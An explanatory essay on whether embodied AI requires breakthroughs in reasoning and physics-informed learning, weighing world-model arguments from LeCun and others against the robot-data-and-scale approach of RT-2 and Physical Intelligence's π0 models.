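# Does embodied AI need breakthroughs in reasoning and physics-informed learning first?

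## What the claim says and what counts as realising embodied AI

Embodied AI, also commonly called physical AI, is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a vehicle. Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes the two terms. It includes simulated agents in embodied AI, and adaptive traffic lights, which have no single body, in physical AI. VerWey (2026), in a primer for policymakers also titled *Physical AI*, notes that people frequently use the terms interchangeably. The difference hardly matters for the question of when capable robots will arrive.

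Describing an action is much easier for current AI than carrying it out. The Shanghai monograph gives the example of a system that correctly explains how to pick up a glass but cannot estimate its mass, hold it steadily, detect that it is starting to slip or adjust the grip. Researchers disagree about what would close this gap. One answer is that realising embodied AI requires breakthroughs in reasoning and in physics-informed learning.

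Reasoning means working out intermediate steps, such as a plan or a cause, before acting or answering. Physics-informed learning is machine learning with known physical laws built in. The laws can go into the training objective (for example, by penalising predictions that violate conservation of energy), the structure of the model, or the simulator used to train a robot. A world model predicts what will happen next, often given an action. It may learn this from video alone, without built-in physical laws, so a person can believe that robots need good physical prediction and still doubt that they need physics-informed learning.

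The truth of the claim depends on what "requires", "breakthrough" and "realised" mean.

### Three readings of "requires"

On the strictest reading, no robot will achieve embodied AI without the breakthroughs, so a single counterexample would refute the claim. The claim also needs its own evidence, because it does not follow from the definition of embodied AI. The Shanghai monograph's definition of physical AI allows representations to be only implicit and actions to be chosen without symbolic reasoning. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that robots could behave intelligently by coupling sensing directly to movement, with no central description of the world. Neither point proves that a robot could do most manual work that way.

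On a weaker reading, the breakthroughs would be sufficient for embodied AI, but so might something else, such as far more robot data. A robot that failed despite excellent reasoning and physics would count against this reading, but the success of another route would not. Control theory supplies cases of such failure. The Shanghai laboratory's *Physical AI* points out that a more complex model cannot recover a contact that the sensors cannot register, and that no controller can compensate for a motor that cannot affect motion in the direction the machine is toppling. Anyone who defends this reading therefore has to add "given adequate sensors and motors", which is a substantial assumption.

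The weakest reading of the claim is that the breakthroughs would only speed up progress towards embodied AI. This is very hard to refute, since nearly any advance speeds it up a little. The reading becomes interesting when someone estimates how many years the breakthroughs would save.

People switch between these readings without saying so. For example, *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) says that physics-informed learning and some kinds of world model "promise" systems that reason about physical processes, a statement compatible with all three readings.

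### What would count as a breakthrough

Robot makers already use physics in training, so "breakthrough" must mean more than that. *Introducing Helix 02* reports that Figure, a humanoid robot maker, trained its robot's balance controller entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 parallel environments. Figure varied the simulated conditions widely to reduce the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real robot. A policy is the function that turns what a robot senses into its next action. Training in a simulator with the laws of motion built in fits the definition of physics-informed learning given above.

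A more useful definition of a breakthrough is an advance that today's methods would not deliver even with more data, more computing power and patient engineering. VerWey reports that analysts expect a moment in robotics like AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition competition. AlexNet is widely called a breakthrough, but it barely meets this definition, because its makers took a known type of neural network and trained it on graphics chips with an unusually large set of labelled pictures. People using different definitions could therefore agree on every fact about the robots of 2035 and still disagree about whether a breakthrough had produced them.

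### Four thresholds for "realised"

There is no natural point at which embodied AI begins. *Physical AI*, the Shanghai monograph, treats capability as a continuum that runs from a fixed feedback regulator to a system that adapts across changing tasks. Arguments about what robots "need" go wrong when one side has a warehouse in mind and the other a household servant, so it helps to cut the continuum in four places:

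1. The fixed-job threshold: a machine does one job in a place that people have arranged for it.
2. The adaptable threshold: a machine copes with new objects and new places without retraining.
3. The general-worker threshold: a machine can do most manual work.
4. The economy-wide threshold: robots are numerous enough, and useful enough, to change the economy at large. This is what "transformative" means, as opposed to success in particular products.

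If embodied AI only has to do fixed jobs, industry achieved it long ago. Amazon reports a million robots in operation, according to VerWey. The claim that embodied AI needs breakthroughs first is therefore false by this standard, and nobody serious defends it.

The adaptable threshold requires transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Transfer is easy to exaggerate. The Shanghai monograph recommends reporting results separately for three conditions: a frozen policy tested on something new, a policy allowed a limited amount of data or practice to adapt, and a policy trained for the specific task. A robot that needs an afternoon of demonstrations in every new kitchen has not met the threshold, though it may be a good product.

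VerWey's example of a robot that works on a car assembly line one moment and sorts a bucket of hundreds of mismatched screws the next is a good test case for the general-worker threshold. He calls such machines aspirational.

The economy-wide threshold also depends on price, factories and repair. VerWey puts the cost of a humanoid at $50,000 to $500,000, and a $500,000 machine that could do any job might still be used for very few. The last two thresholds could also be reached in either order. A very large number of cheap, merely adaptable robots could change the economy before any single robot could do most manual work.

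Three readings and four thresholds make twelve different claims, and evidence for one of them may say nothing about another.

### How a robot's control is layered

Many of the more ambitious robots divide control among layers that run at different speeds. A slow planner at the top, often a model trained on images and text, interprets the request and chooses the next subtask. A faster policy in the middle takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs movements. A very fast controller at the bottom keeps the robot balanced and drives the motors.

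The middle layer is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy made by taking a model pretrained on images and text and training it to output robot actions. A VLA is one kind of robot foundation model, which is a model pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many robot tasks.

Planners run at up to roughly 10 hertz (Hz, or updates per second), policies at tens of hertz up to 200, and balance and motor control at several hundred to 1,000. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, lists 7 to 9 Hz for the planner in Figure's original Helix system and 10 Hz for the one in GR00T N1, a humanoid model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Their policies run at 200 Hz and 120 Hz respectively. Some planners are slower, such as the one in a system called Hi Robot, which sends out a new subtask about once a second. Figure gives 1,000 Hz for the balance controller in Helix 02. An academic humanoid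 in *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) has a 50 Hz policy above a 500 Hz motor interface. One outlier is the robot in *HALO* (2026), a study of people and robots working together, which gets one route plan per episode, a movement command twice a second and balance control at only 50 Hz.

Splitting a system into layers helps because large models are slow to respond. The planner in the original Helix has 7 billion parameters and the policy has 80 million, according to *Leap-VLA* (2026). *LeVERB* (2025), a paper on humanoid control, explains that waiting for a large model makes motion late or jerky, which is a particular problem for a machine that must constantly correct its balance.

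An object in free fall covers its first centimetre in √(2 × 0.01 / 9.8) seconds, or about 0.045 seconds. In that time a 200 Hz policy updates nine times and a 1,000 Hz controller 45 times. A planner at 8 Hz updates every 0.125 seconds, so it will usually not update at all during that time. Better reasoning alone would not enable the planner to catch a slipping glass.

Those counts somewhat overstate how quickly the machines react. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, warns that a controller's nominal frequency is not its reaction time, since sensing and computing add delays. The survey does report evidence that the division of labour helps. HiRT, a system in which a slow model guides a fast policy, raised success on unfamiliar tasks with moving objects from 48% to 75%.

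A breakthrough in reasoning would mostly improve the top layer, while physics can be built into any layer. The division into layers may also need work. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which draws on how brains organise movement, observes that people still typically design these hierarchies by hand and fix them in advance, and describes learned, flexible hierarchies as an unsolved problem.

### Emptying an unfamiliar dishwasher

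Suppose someone asks a robot to empty the dishwasher in a kitchen that was not in its training data. Most of the job is manipulation, meaning handling objects rather than moving about. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* lists what makes dishes hard to handle: cluttered stacks, slippery or fragile items, tolerances of about a centimetre in the racks, and no two loads alike. The table shows what each step of the unloading requires.

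| Step | Planning | Predicting physical effects | Touch | Past experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the dishes are clean | Yes: unload, or stop and ask | No | Slightly: greasy surfaces | Yes: what clean dishes look like |
| Open the door | No | Yes: the door swings down towards the robot | Yes: resistance of the latch | Yes: where handles usually are |
| Choose which rack to empty first | Yes | Yes: water on upturned mugs can drip onto the plates below | No | Yes: many people start at the bottom |
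| Lift out a wet glass | No | Yes: weight, friction, neighbours that may topple | Yes: grip force and slip | Yes: grasps that worked before |
| Find where glasses belong | Yes: search, and keep track of opened cupboards | No | No | Yes: typical kitchen layouts |
| Stack the bowls | Slightly: large ones first | Yes: whether the pile will stand | Yes: the moment of contact | Yes: familiar shapes |
| Cope with a full shelf | Yes: find another place | Yes: what can move without falling | Yes: pushing gently | Slightly |

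Every row includes past experience, and much of the disagreement comes from that column. For a robot, past experience usually means recorded examples, many of them collected by teleoperation, where a person controls the robot remotely. One robot might start with the bottom rack because it predicts that lifting the mugs will spill water on the dry plates. Another might start there because the people in its training data did. The two robots would behave identically in an ordinary kitchen.

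To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something. If one mug is left upright and full of dirty water, the copied habit of lifting and tilting will spill it. For physical properties, *Physical AI*, the Shanghai monograph, suggests paired trials that keep the appearance the same while changing the mass or friction. These could use two opaque jugs that look alike, one of them half full. Even perfect planning could not reveal which was heavier before the first lift, so a good response has to start with touch or the load sensed at the joints. The monograph gives little weight to a robot's verbal explanation of what it is doing, which seems right.

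The columns overlap more than the table suggests. NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason1* (2025), which presents models for reasoning about the physical world, counts four abilities as embodied reasoning: interpreting messy sensor data, predicting the effects of actions, respecting constraints such as friction, and learning from interaction, which NVIDIA left to future work. By that definition, much of the "physics" half of the claim is already part of the "reasoning" half.

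A robot has done something close to this job. Figure's video shows Helix 02 unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen. The company says the four-minute run of 61 actions involved no human intervention. The robot has palm cameras and fingertip sensors that detect forces as small as three grams. But The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure published neither an error rate nor the number of attempts, that the dishes were plastic, and that nobody knows how the robot would manage in a different kitchen. The video is decent evidence about the fixed-job threshold but offers very little about the adaptable threshold, which applies here because the task includes the word "unfamiliar".

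### Four positions on what is missing

Some researchers hold that reasoning and physics must come first. In *Embodied AI*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) want to combine language models, which can plan but overlook physical constraints, with world models, which capture those constraints but are weak at planning. *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025) treats the four terms in its title as stages, each enabling the next.

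Others think robot data and scale are enough. Figure says its system moved from laundry and packages to dishes with "nothing more than new data".

A third camp puts touch and the body first, arguing that hands, sensors, motors and batteries limit how fast embodied AI can advance. VerWey observes that much of this hardware improves far more slowly than software.

The remaining position is that digital AI will solve robotics, because AI systems that can do research on computers will be faster than people at finding whatever robots lack.

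## The case that reasoning and physics must come first

Supporters of this position usually assert one or two parts of it. Assembled in its strongest form, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Ordinary surroundings keep producing cases that nobody foresaw.
2. A policy trained by imitation is reliable only in cases that resemble its recorded examples.
3. In all other cases, acting well takes causal reasoning and the prediction of physical effects.
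4. Present methods supply neither reliably.
5. Therefore, robots that can work in ordinary surroundings need breakthroughs in reasoning and in physics-informed learning.

The conclusion applies to the adaptable threshold and those above it. It does not apply to a machine on a fixed job, because people have already removed the surprises from that job.

### How well the premises hold up

Ordinary surroundings are full of surprises, and these matter more than they may seem to because household jobs are long. Figure's dishwasher run took 61 actions. A robot that got each action right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would complete such a run without a mistake only 54% of the time (0.99^61). At 99.9% per action, it would do so 94% of the time.

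A fair version of the claim about imitation is that errors become more common the further a case lies from the recordings, and that nobody knows in advance how quickly. The word "resemble" is too vague because nobody can say how close a new kitchen must be to the recorded ones. With that word, the claim can be read as a truism (a policy works where it works) or as the false claim that imitation never transfers.

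To explain why unfamiliar cases would take causal reasoning, *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) uses a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It separates three kinds of question: what usually accompanies what, what will happen if I do this, and what would have happened if something had been different. In the tutorial's example, a person above water immediately sees that diving in would be catastrophic if the water were gone. A collection of successful dives would not show this, because it would contain no empty pools.

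The evidence that present methods fall short is patchy. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes systematic errors in even basic physical reasoning, but calls research on these failures sparse. *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* cites a model that did well on questions about synthetic videos of colliding objects, but got only 26.9% of causal questions right when people wrote them, against 71.4% for humans. On puzzles that require intervening in a simple simulated world, the best trained agent solved 57.5% and humans about 88%. These figures come from papers published in 2022 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of the size of the gap today.

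Language models' recent success in mathematics does not settle the question either. *Cosmos-Reason1* contrasts mathematics and programming, where a model manipulates symbols under fixed rules, with physical settings, where the inputs are incomplete and ambiguous.

### Why watching may never be enough

In *Physically Viable World Models*, Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) give the best argument for the last two premises. They point out that different physical systems can look identical until something acts on them.

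For example, friction slows a block sliding on a level floor at a rate of μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The mass cancels out, so a 1 kg block and a 4 kg block with the same μ and starting speed come to a halt in the same way. A model could predict a million videos of these slides perfectly and still be unable to identify the heavier block. If a robot instead pushes each block from rest with a force F of 10 newtons, a block that moves accelerates at F/m − μg, where m is its mass. With μ = 0.3, the light block accelerates at about 7 metres per second squared, while the heavy block stays put because it takes almost 12 newtons to overcome its friction.

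Thorpe and colleagues built simulated scenes on this principle. In one, a ball hits towers of the same shape made of wood or steel. In another, a robot arm makes the same pushing motion against a wall, but the contact height or floor friction changes. They report that existing models gave plausible explanations, videos and plans while missing the variable that decided the outcome. They argue that more passive video might make the predictions look better without fixing this, so embodied AI "requires" world models that represent whatever physical structure determines an action's result.

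This argument tries to show that something is necessary, while most supporters argue only that it would be useful. But the requirement it establishes is modest. Thorpe and colleagues concede that a model may recover the right dynamics given rich interventions, targeted measurements or strong prior assumptions. They also allow the part that predicts effects to be learned from data. In the block example, a single push resolves the ambiguity, and robot recordings contain many pushes. Someone can therefore accept the whole case against passive video and still want to train on robot data.

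They reply that training on actions removes the ambiguity only for the kinds of action and material in the data. That may be right, but this repeats the earlier claim about imitation, and the block example adds no new support for it.

### LeCun's planning argument

Yann LeCun, who received the 2018 Turing Award and founded the world-model company AMI Labs, makes the best-known version of this case. In a talk covered by Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he argued that an agent with a world model can plan. It imagines an action, predicts the result, compares the result with its goal, repeats this for other actions or chains of actions, and carries out the best. He said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and he called acting without such predictions "a very bad way to produce an action".

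This is almost true by definition for planning by search, but a robot can act without searching, as Brooks argued. *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* defines embodied interaction simply as a rule for choosing actions from past observations and an instruction, and it marks reasoning as "optional" for interaction in its comparison of the four capabilities. Prediction can also take place before the robot is switched on. Figure's balance controller learned in a simulator, and a controller trained that way doesn't need to simulate anything while it keeps the robot upright.

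LeCun's second version of the argument is harder to answer. Speaking in Seoul in October 2026, he asked how anyone could make sure that a system will act properly or safely if it cannot predict the consequences of its own actions (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). A policy without prediction may work very well, but nobody can check its response to a strange situation before the robot carries it out. If a household robot has to be safe around a toddler, prediction seems necessary. But the predictions would have to be right in strange situations, which is the ability in dispute.

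His evidence is mostly about what robots still cannot do. In Seoul he said that no robot can match what a ten-year-old does without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, though any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that he said in Paris a month earlier that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence.

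The absence of these robots shows that something is missing, but not what it is. Hardware may be part of the explanation, since a ten-year-old has hands and skin that no robot has matched. Data may be another part. In an interview covered by IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, LeCun himself estimated that a large language model trains on about 100 terabytes of text, and that a child takes in about as much through the eyes by the age of four (16,000 waking hours at 2 megabytes per second). The teenager has well over a decade of sensory experience before spending a few hours learning to drive. This supports the case for more and richer data at least as much as the case for a new kind of reasoning.

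LeCun's position also supports only part of the claim, because he wants world models to learn physical regularities from observation. A preprint he co-wrote shows how far this approach might go, according to a second-hand account in HeadTopics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots*. A model predicts where a boat will land if it steers left across a river. The boat lands two metres further downstream than predicted because of a current the model could not detect. To estimate where the boat would have landed had it steered right, the system adds the same two metres to its prediction for steering right. This is a small piece of causal reasoning that uses no equations for flowing water, but it does include a little physics, because it assumes that the effects of steering and current add up over short intervals.

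LeCun does not expect quick results. He said at Brown that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. He is not a neutral judge of the alternatives, because AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to pursue his own approach.

### Knowing the laws and applying them

Other supporters emphasise physics itself. *The Physics-Physical Reasoning Interplay is Key for Future Embodied World Models*, a position paper from the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, distinguishes physics reasoning (understanding the laws of nature) from physical reasoning (applying those laws to predict what will happen).

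Lifting a glass shows the difference between physics reasoning and physical reasoning. Physics reasoning is working out that two fingers can hold a glass if 2μN ≥ mg, where μ is the coefficient of friction, N is the force each finger applies, and mg is the glass's weight. For a 300-gram glass with μ = 0.5, each finger must press with about 3 newtons, but if water lowers μ to 0.2, each needs more than 7. Physical reasoning is judging that this particular glass is wet and needs the firmer grip. The robot has to estimate μ this way because the formula doesn't give its value.

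The position paper maintains that future world models "require" both kinds of reasoning. This requirement applies to robots only if they need world models. The paper also calls for machines to internalise physical laws as humans do when they learn to interact with the world, but this comparison raises a problem for its argument. Waiters carry full trays without knowing any formula for friction. They evidently have physical reasoning, and any physics reasoning they have is implicit and learned from experience. A robot might learn it the same way.

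*Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* illustrates its four stages with cars. Perception counts the cars in a picture. Reasoning calculates that a car travelling at 25 metres per second and accelerating at 3 metres per second squared will catch a car 100 metres ahead, moving at a steady 10 metres per second, in about 4.57 seconds. Modelling predicts where a turning car will go next. Interaction outputs a steering angle and a throttle setting.

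As evidence that the earlier stages help the later ones, the survey cites systems that predict motion more stably because physical structure, such as conservation relations, constrains their predictions. It also cites navigation and driving systems that plan with predicted futures. But it describes the stages as interdependent "rather than a rigid sequence" and acknowledges that the examples do not prove a universal pipeline. This is right, because evidence that a predictive model improves driving does not show that driving is impossible without one. The survey also lists alternative ways forward: physics engines with hard constraints, systems that combine learned perception with symbolic reasoning, or learning through active intervention, which might produce a robot with no physical laws built in.

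### The 2035 roadmap and the efficiency argument

*AI+HW 2035*, by Chen and 29 co-authors including LeCun, places the "next leap" in AI in combining learning from data with the laws of physics. They are more cautious about latent world models, which predict in an abstract internal representation rather than in pixels, saying that these "may provide a foundation" for combining symbolic reasoning, physical priors and more efficient decision-making. They do not say here that robots must wait. The obstacles they list for the area are a lack of shared benchmarks, datasets and scalable solvers.

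The roadmap uses much stronger language about hardware than about reasoning and physics, calling the joint design of models, software and hardware "a prerequisite rather than an optimization" for AI in the physical world. A robot has to respond within milliseconds while running on a battery, and the energy its computer uses affects how many hours it can work per charge. This emphasis on hardware weakens the roadmap as proof that reasoning and physics must come first.

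The roadmap does help a different argument, that built-in laws would make robots cheaper to train and run. The block illustrates the saving in data. A robot that knows the law and the friction can push once, measure the acceleration a, calculate the mass as F/(a + μg), and predict the result of every other push on that floor. Without the law, it needs examples across many forces, masses and surfaces.

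Chen and colleagues write that embedding physical laws and causal structure can "dramatically" reduce both data and computing. But they are describing specialised AI for science, engineering and physical modelling, where people generally know which equations apply. A kitchen robot encounters glass, sponge, dough and water within a few minutes. Thorpe and colleagues want a system to choose a suitable physical model for each question, and they call automating that choice the central open problem.

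Physics may also reduce the need for real data indirectly, by helping to generate synthetic data. In *RoboScape*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues train a world model on both video and physical knowledge so that it can generate realistic robot footage where real footage is scarce. This use of physics supports the strategy of scaling up data.

The saving in onboard computing is less certain. A policy running at 200 Hz has 5 milliseconds per update. If it compared 100 possible actions by predicting ten steps ahead for each, it would need 1,000 predictions in that time. An onboard computer could evaluate a simple formula that often, but it could not run a video-generating model that often. Built-in laws save computing when they replace a large network with something small, or when they are applied during training. If they add a simulation before every movement, they will use more computing than they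 save.

### Where "useful" becomes "necessary"

If all four premises are true, robots need some way to predict physical effects in unfamiliar cases and do not have a reliable one now. The premises do not establish that anyone must build physical laws into a model, because a model might learn them. They also do not establish that the missing ability takes a breakthrough, because the fourth premise describes present methods only at their present scale, and the conclusion requires it to hold at any scale.

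Some people who accept the premises draw other conclusions. Vincent Mitchell of General Intuition, a company that trains models on recordings of video games, agrees that robots must anticipate the consequences of their actions, but ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille* reports that he blames the slow progress of robotics mainly on a lack of training data. *Embodied GPT-5.1* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a general model of images and text, never explicitly trained on physical simulation, could develop the abilities of a working world model. If one could, no separate physics breakthrough would be needed.

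Even the most emphatic statements tend to support this case less than they seem to. NDTV Profit's *Jensen Huang's Next AI Frontier* describes an old talk in which the chief executive of NVIDIA, which sells chips and simulation software to robot makers, said that the next wave of AI "requires" a grasp of physical laws, friction, inertia, and cause and effect. His example was a dog that sees a ball roll off a kitchen counter and runs around to fetch it. The dog certainly predicts something, but it does so without being given equations, so the example doesn't show that AI must be given them.

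Supporters' best answer is that breakthroughs in reasoning and physics-informed learning are necessary in practice. Enough data might cover every case in principle, but there are too many cases to record. If a task depends on twelve factors (weight, wetness, lighting and so on) and each can take ten values, there are a trillion combinations. Ten thousand robots each recording one combination a minute would need about 190 years. A physical law covers all the combinations at once, and no known alternative does so as compactly.

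Critics can object that no one needs to record every combination, because a policy that has learned the effects of weight and wetness separately may cope with a glass that is both heavy and wet. Supporters can reply that learning separate effects that combine correctly *is* learning physical structure. If a model trained only on robot data works in any kitchen, they will say that it learned the physics from that data and could not have worked otherwise.

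That is a good reply, but it defends the need for physical understanding by giving up the need for physics-informed learning. It also makes the position very hard to refute, since any robot that succeeds counts as evidence for it. To keep the claim testable, supporters would have to predict that policies trained without built-in physical laws will stop improving at some stated level, for instance on objects whose weight or friction does not match their appearance.

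### Whether they have to come first

Some work on embodied reasoning also suggests that reasoning and physics need not come strictly before embodied interaction. *WoW* (2025) grounds its world model in such interaction, and *Cosmos-Reason1* similarly includes learning from interaction in embodied reasoning. *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* places interaction last but recommends using the prediction errors a robot meets during contact to correct its physical model, so that the final stage improves the earlier ones.

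If physical understanding comes partly from acting, robots have to push and drop things before the breakthrough arrives, and robotics and physical understanding will probably develop together. Supporters of the breakthrough-first view can answer that a few hundred laboratory robots, or simulated ones, could supply this experience long before robots are good enough to sell. Whether that would be enough depends on how much physical variety a model needs to encounter.

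## The case that robot data and scale are enough

If physical understanding comes partly from acting, one way to gain it is to collect a very large record of robots acting. Advocates of robot data and scale expect policies without built-in physical laws to keep improving as that record grows, much as language models improved with more text. They think the method already exists and the remaining work is data, practice and engineering. On this view, embodied AI doesn't need a breakthrough in the sense defined earlier.

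The approach is to pretrain one large network on broad data and then adapt it with a smaller amount of better data. Physical Intelligence, a start-up that builds models for other companies' robots, points out that general language models replaced specialised language software because broad pretraining made them better at the same tasks, and it expects the same to happen in robotics. According to *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast from Sequoia Capital, which has invested in Physical Intelligence, the start-up's chief executive Karol Hausman and his colleague Tobi Springenberg think robotics has been held back by a lack of intelligence rather than by hardware. They therefore agree with the breakthrough-first camp that robots lack intelligence, but disagree about how to provide it.

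Understanding AI, a newsletter, compares the state of robotics to that of language models after GPT-3, the 2020 model that could do many tasks without specific training for each. Reliable coding agents took five more years, but anyone who knew where to look could already see the potential in 2020. In this analogy, the robotics equivalent of GPT-3 is RT-2, a Google model from July 2023.

### From a picture to a movement

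*RT-2* was the first model to be called a vision-language-action model (VLA). Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) took models that could already answer questions about images and trained them to output robot movements as well. Each movement is encoded as eight whole numbers. One indicates whether to stop, three give the change in the gripper's position, three give the change in its rotation, and the last sets how far it opens. Every quantity except the stop signal has 256 possible values. If the gripper could move up to 20 centimetres along one axis in a single command, each value would cover just under a millimetre.

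The robot then runs a loop:

1. The camera takes a picture.
2. The model receives the picture and a question, such as what the robot should do to pick up the can.
3. The model outputs eight numbers.
4. The robot moves its gripper a few centimetres accordingly, and the loop starts again with a new picture.

A simple job can take dozens of rounds. The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, was too big to run on the robot, so it ran in a data centre at one to three rounds a second. A version with 5 billion parameters ran at about five rounds a second.

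Google had people teleoperate 13 robots in an office kitchen for 17 months to collect the training data. Understanding AI puts the total at more than 130,000 episodes, or about 20 per robot per day. Brohan and colleagues kept mixing in images and text from the web during training, because models trained on robot data alone generalised less well.

In a famous demonstration of a model trained on this mixture of web and robot data, Google's researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter with photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did so, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. The model had connected her name and face, which it learned from the web, to a movement it learned from robot data recorded in a kitchen.

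Brohan and colleagues acknowledge that RT-2's physical skills stayed within the range of the robot data, and that web data only helped the model use those skills in new ways. Web data can help a robot identify which glass to lift, but RT-2 provides no evidence that it can teach a robot to grip a wet one. Brohan and colleagues also thought robot data was unlikely to match the web's billions of examples in the near future.

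### Fifty actions at once

RT-2's movements were jerky, partly because it sent the robot new instructions less often than the ideal rate of about 50 times a second. Hausman and four other members of the RT-2 team left to co-found Physical Intelligence, whose first model dealt with this problem. *π0* (Black, Brown et al., 2024) adds a new 300-million-parameter network, the "action expert", to a 3-billion-parameter model of images and text. The action expert outputs a "chunk" of 50 future actions at once, which covers one second of movement at 50 Hz.

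It produces the chunk by flow matching, a relative of the methods that generate images. Training works as follows. Take a recorded chunk A, and let o stand for what the robot observed at the time: two or three camera images, the instruction and the joint angles. Draw a chunk of pure random noise, ε. Pick a number τ between 0 and 1 and blend the two:

X = τA + (1 − τ)ε

When τ is 0, X is all noise, and when τ is 1 it is the recorded movement. As τ increases, X travels in a straight line from ε to A, with velocity A − ε. The network v, with adjustable weights θ, sees only X, o and τ, and has to guess that velocity. Training minimises its average squared error:

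L(θ) = E‖v(X, o, τ; θ) − (A − ε)‖²

Black and colleagues write the target as ε − A, but their procedure for generating actions needs A − ε, so the sign looks like a misprint.

To generate a movement, the robot starts from fresh noise and adds a tenth of the network's predicted velocity in each of ten steps. Suppose the action is a single number, the noise is −0.4 and the right action is 0.8. The correct velocity is then 1.2, so each step adds 0.12, and the number reaches 0.8 after ten steps.

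This is a roundabout way to output 50 actions, but it avoids averaging incompatible movements. Suppose half the people in the recordings reached around the left side of a cup and half around the right. A network trained to output one best answer by squared error would output the average, and the robot would drive its hand into the cup. With flow matching, the early guesses may point at the average, but as X becomes less noisy it moves closer to one side, and the later guesses point to that side. Different random starts therefore lead to different, sensible movements.

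Chunking can slow a robot's reactions. A robot that carried out a full second of actions without looking would be far too late to catch a slipping glass, so robots often carry out only the beginning of a chunk before generating the next.

L(θ) has no terms for mass, friction or gravity and only measures how closely the output matches what a person did. Anything π0 has learned about physics came from the recordings, so its training isn't physics-informed. The later successes of these models count against the claim that robots need physics-informed learning.

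### New homes and the robot's own mistakes

Black and colleagues pretrained π0 on about 10,000 hours of their own recordings, covering 68 tasks on seven types of robot set-up, plus an open dataset from 22 robots. They then fine-tuned it on cleaner data for difficult jobs such as folding laundry. They argue that both stages matter because polished demonstrations rarely contain mistakes, so they don't teach recovery, while messy ones don't teach efficiency.

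Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) addresses the adaptable threshold, and describes generalisation to new settings and objects as the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility. The company says the model could clean up a kitchen or bedroom it had never been in. Some outside support comes from *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain's (2026) assessment of the evidence on household robots for the research institute Epoch AI. They found that the company's models do generalise to unseen homes and novel objects in laundry folding and tidying, but that transfer was essentially untested for the other household tasks they looked at. Even in laundry and tidying, nobody had shown a robot adapting to an unfamiliar appliance or an object in an unexpected state.

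The next step was practice. A policy that imitates people can at best do as well as they did, and its small errors compound. To go beyond imitation, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, let robots learn from their own attempts:

- The robot tries the task. A person labels the attempt a success or a failure, and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
- A second network learns from these attempts to estimate how many steps remain until the task is finished.
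- A program uses those estimates to grade each action. Say the estimate is 400 steps, and 50 steps later it is 320. The robot has saved 30 steps compared with what the network expected, so the action gets a good grade. Had the estimate only fallen to 390, it would have got a bad one.
- The policy trains on everything, good and bad, with the grade as an extra input. Afterwards the robot asks it for good actions only.

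On some of the hardest tasks, this practice more than doubled the robot's output per hour and roughly halved its failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without interruption, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two. These runs are impressive, but halving failures could mean going from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Cutting failures from 10% to 0.1%, roughly the rate of the best warehouse robots, takes almost seven halvings. Only experiments can show whether more practice would keep halving failures, and each halving may get harder as the remaining failures become rarer and stranger.

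The company did less well on the "Robot Olympics", a set of very difficult household challenges it attempted in December 2025 with a fine-tuned model. Rivière and Denain put the average success rate at around 52%. But most of the tasks took under nine hours of task-specific data, and in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the challenge's creator admits that he had wildly underestimated robots with cameras and simple grippers.

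### The newest models

In April 2026 the company released π0.7, a model with about 5 billion parameters. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes training it on far messier data than before, including failed attempts, recordings of earlier models at work and videos of people. Simply adding this data would have taught the model a mix of good and bad habits, so the team labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. The labels were meant to let the model learn from a bad attempt without copying it. The model also accepts a description of the next subtask and a picture of what the scene should look like soon. A small world model generates that picture, so the distinction between VLAs and world models is becoming less clear.

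Ai and colleagues report that π0.7, without task-specific training, matches their specialised models at making espresso. They also report that it folded a T-shirt using a robot for which it had no laundry training data, and did about as well as expert operators controlling that robot by hand for the first time.

Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), calls this "the first signs of compositional generalization", meaning the model can recombine skills it learned separately. This lends some support to the critics' reply about the trillion combinations. But recombining skills is not quite the same as recombining physical properties. A robot that can open a drawer and hold a potato may manage an air fryer but still misjudge a glass that is both heavier and wetter than any it has held.

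A person talked π0.7 through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, step by step. Ai and colleagues could then use those instructions to train a planner so that the robot could do the job alone. In the coached version, the movements transferred to a new appliance, but the plan came from a human. Someone who thinks reasoning is the bottleneck can reasonably cite this as evidence. Ai and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier models often struggled even with instructions from their own training data without fine-tuning for the task.

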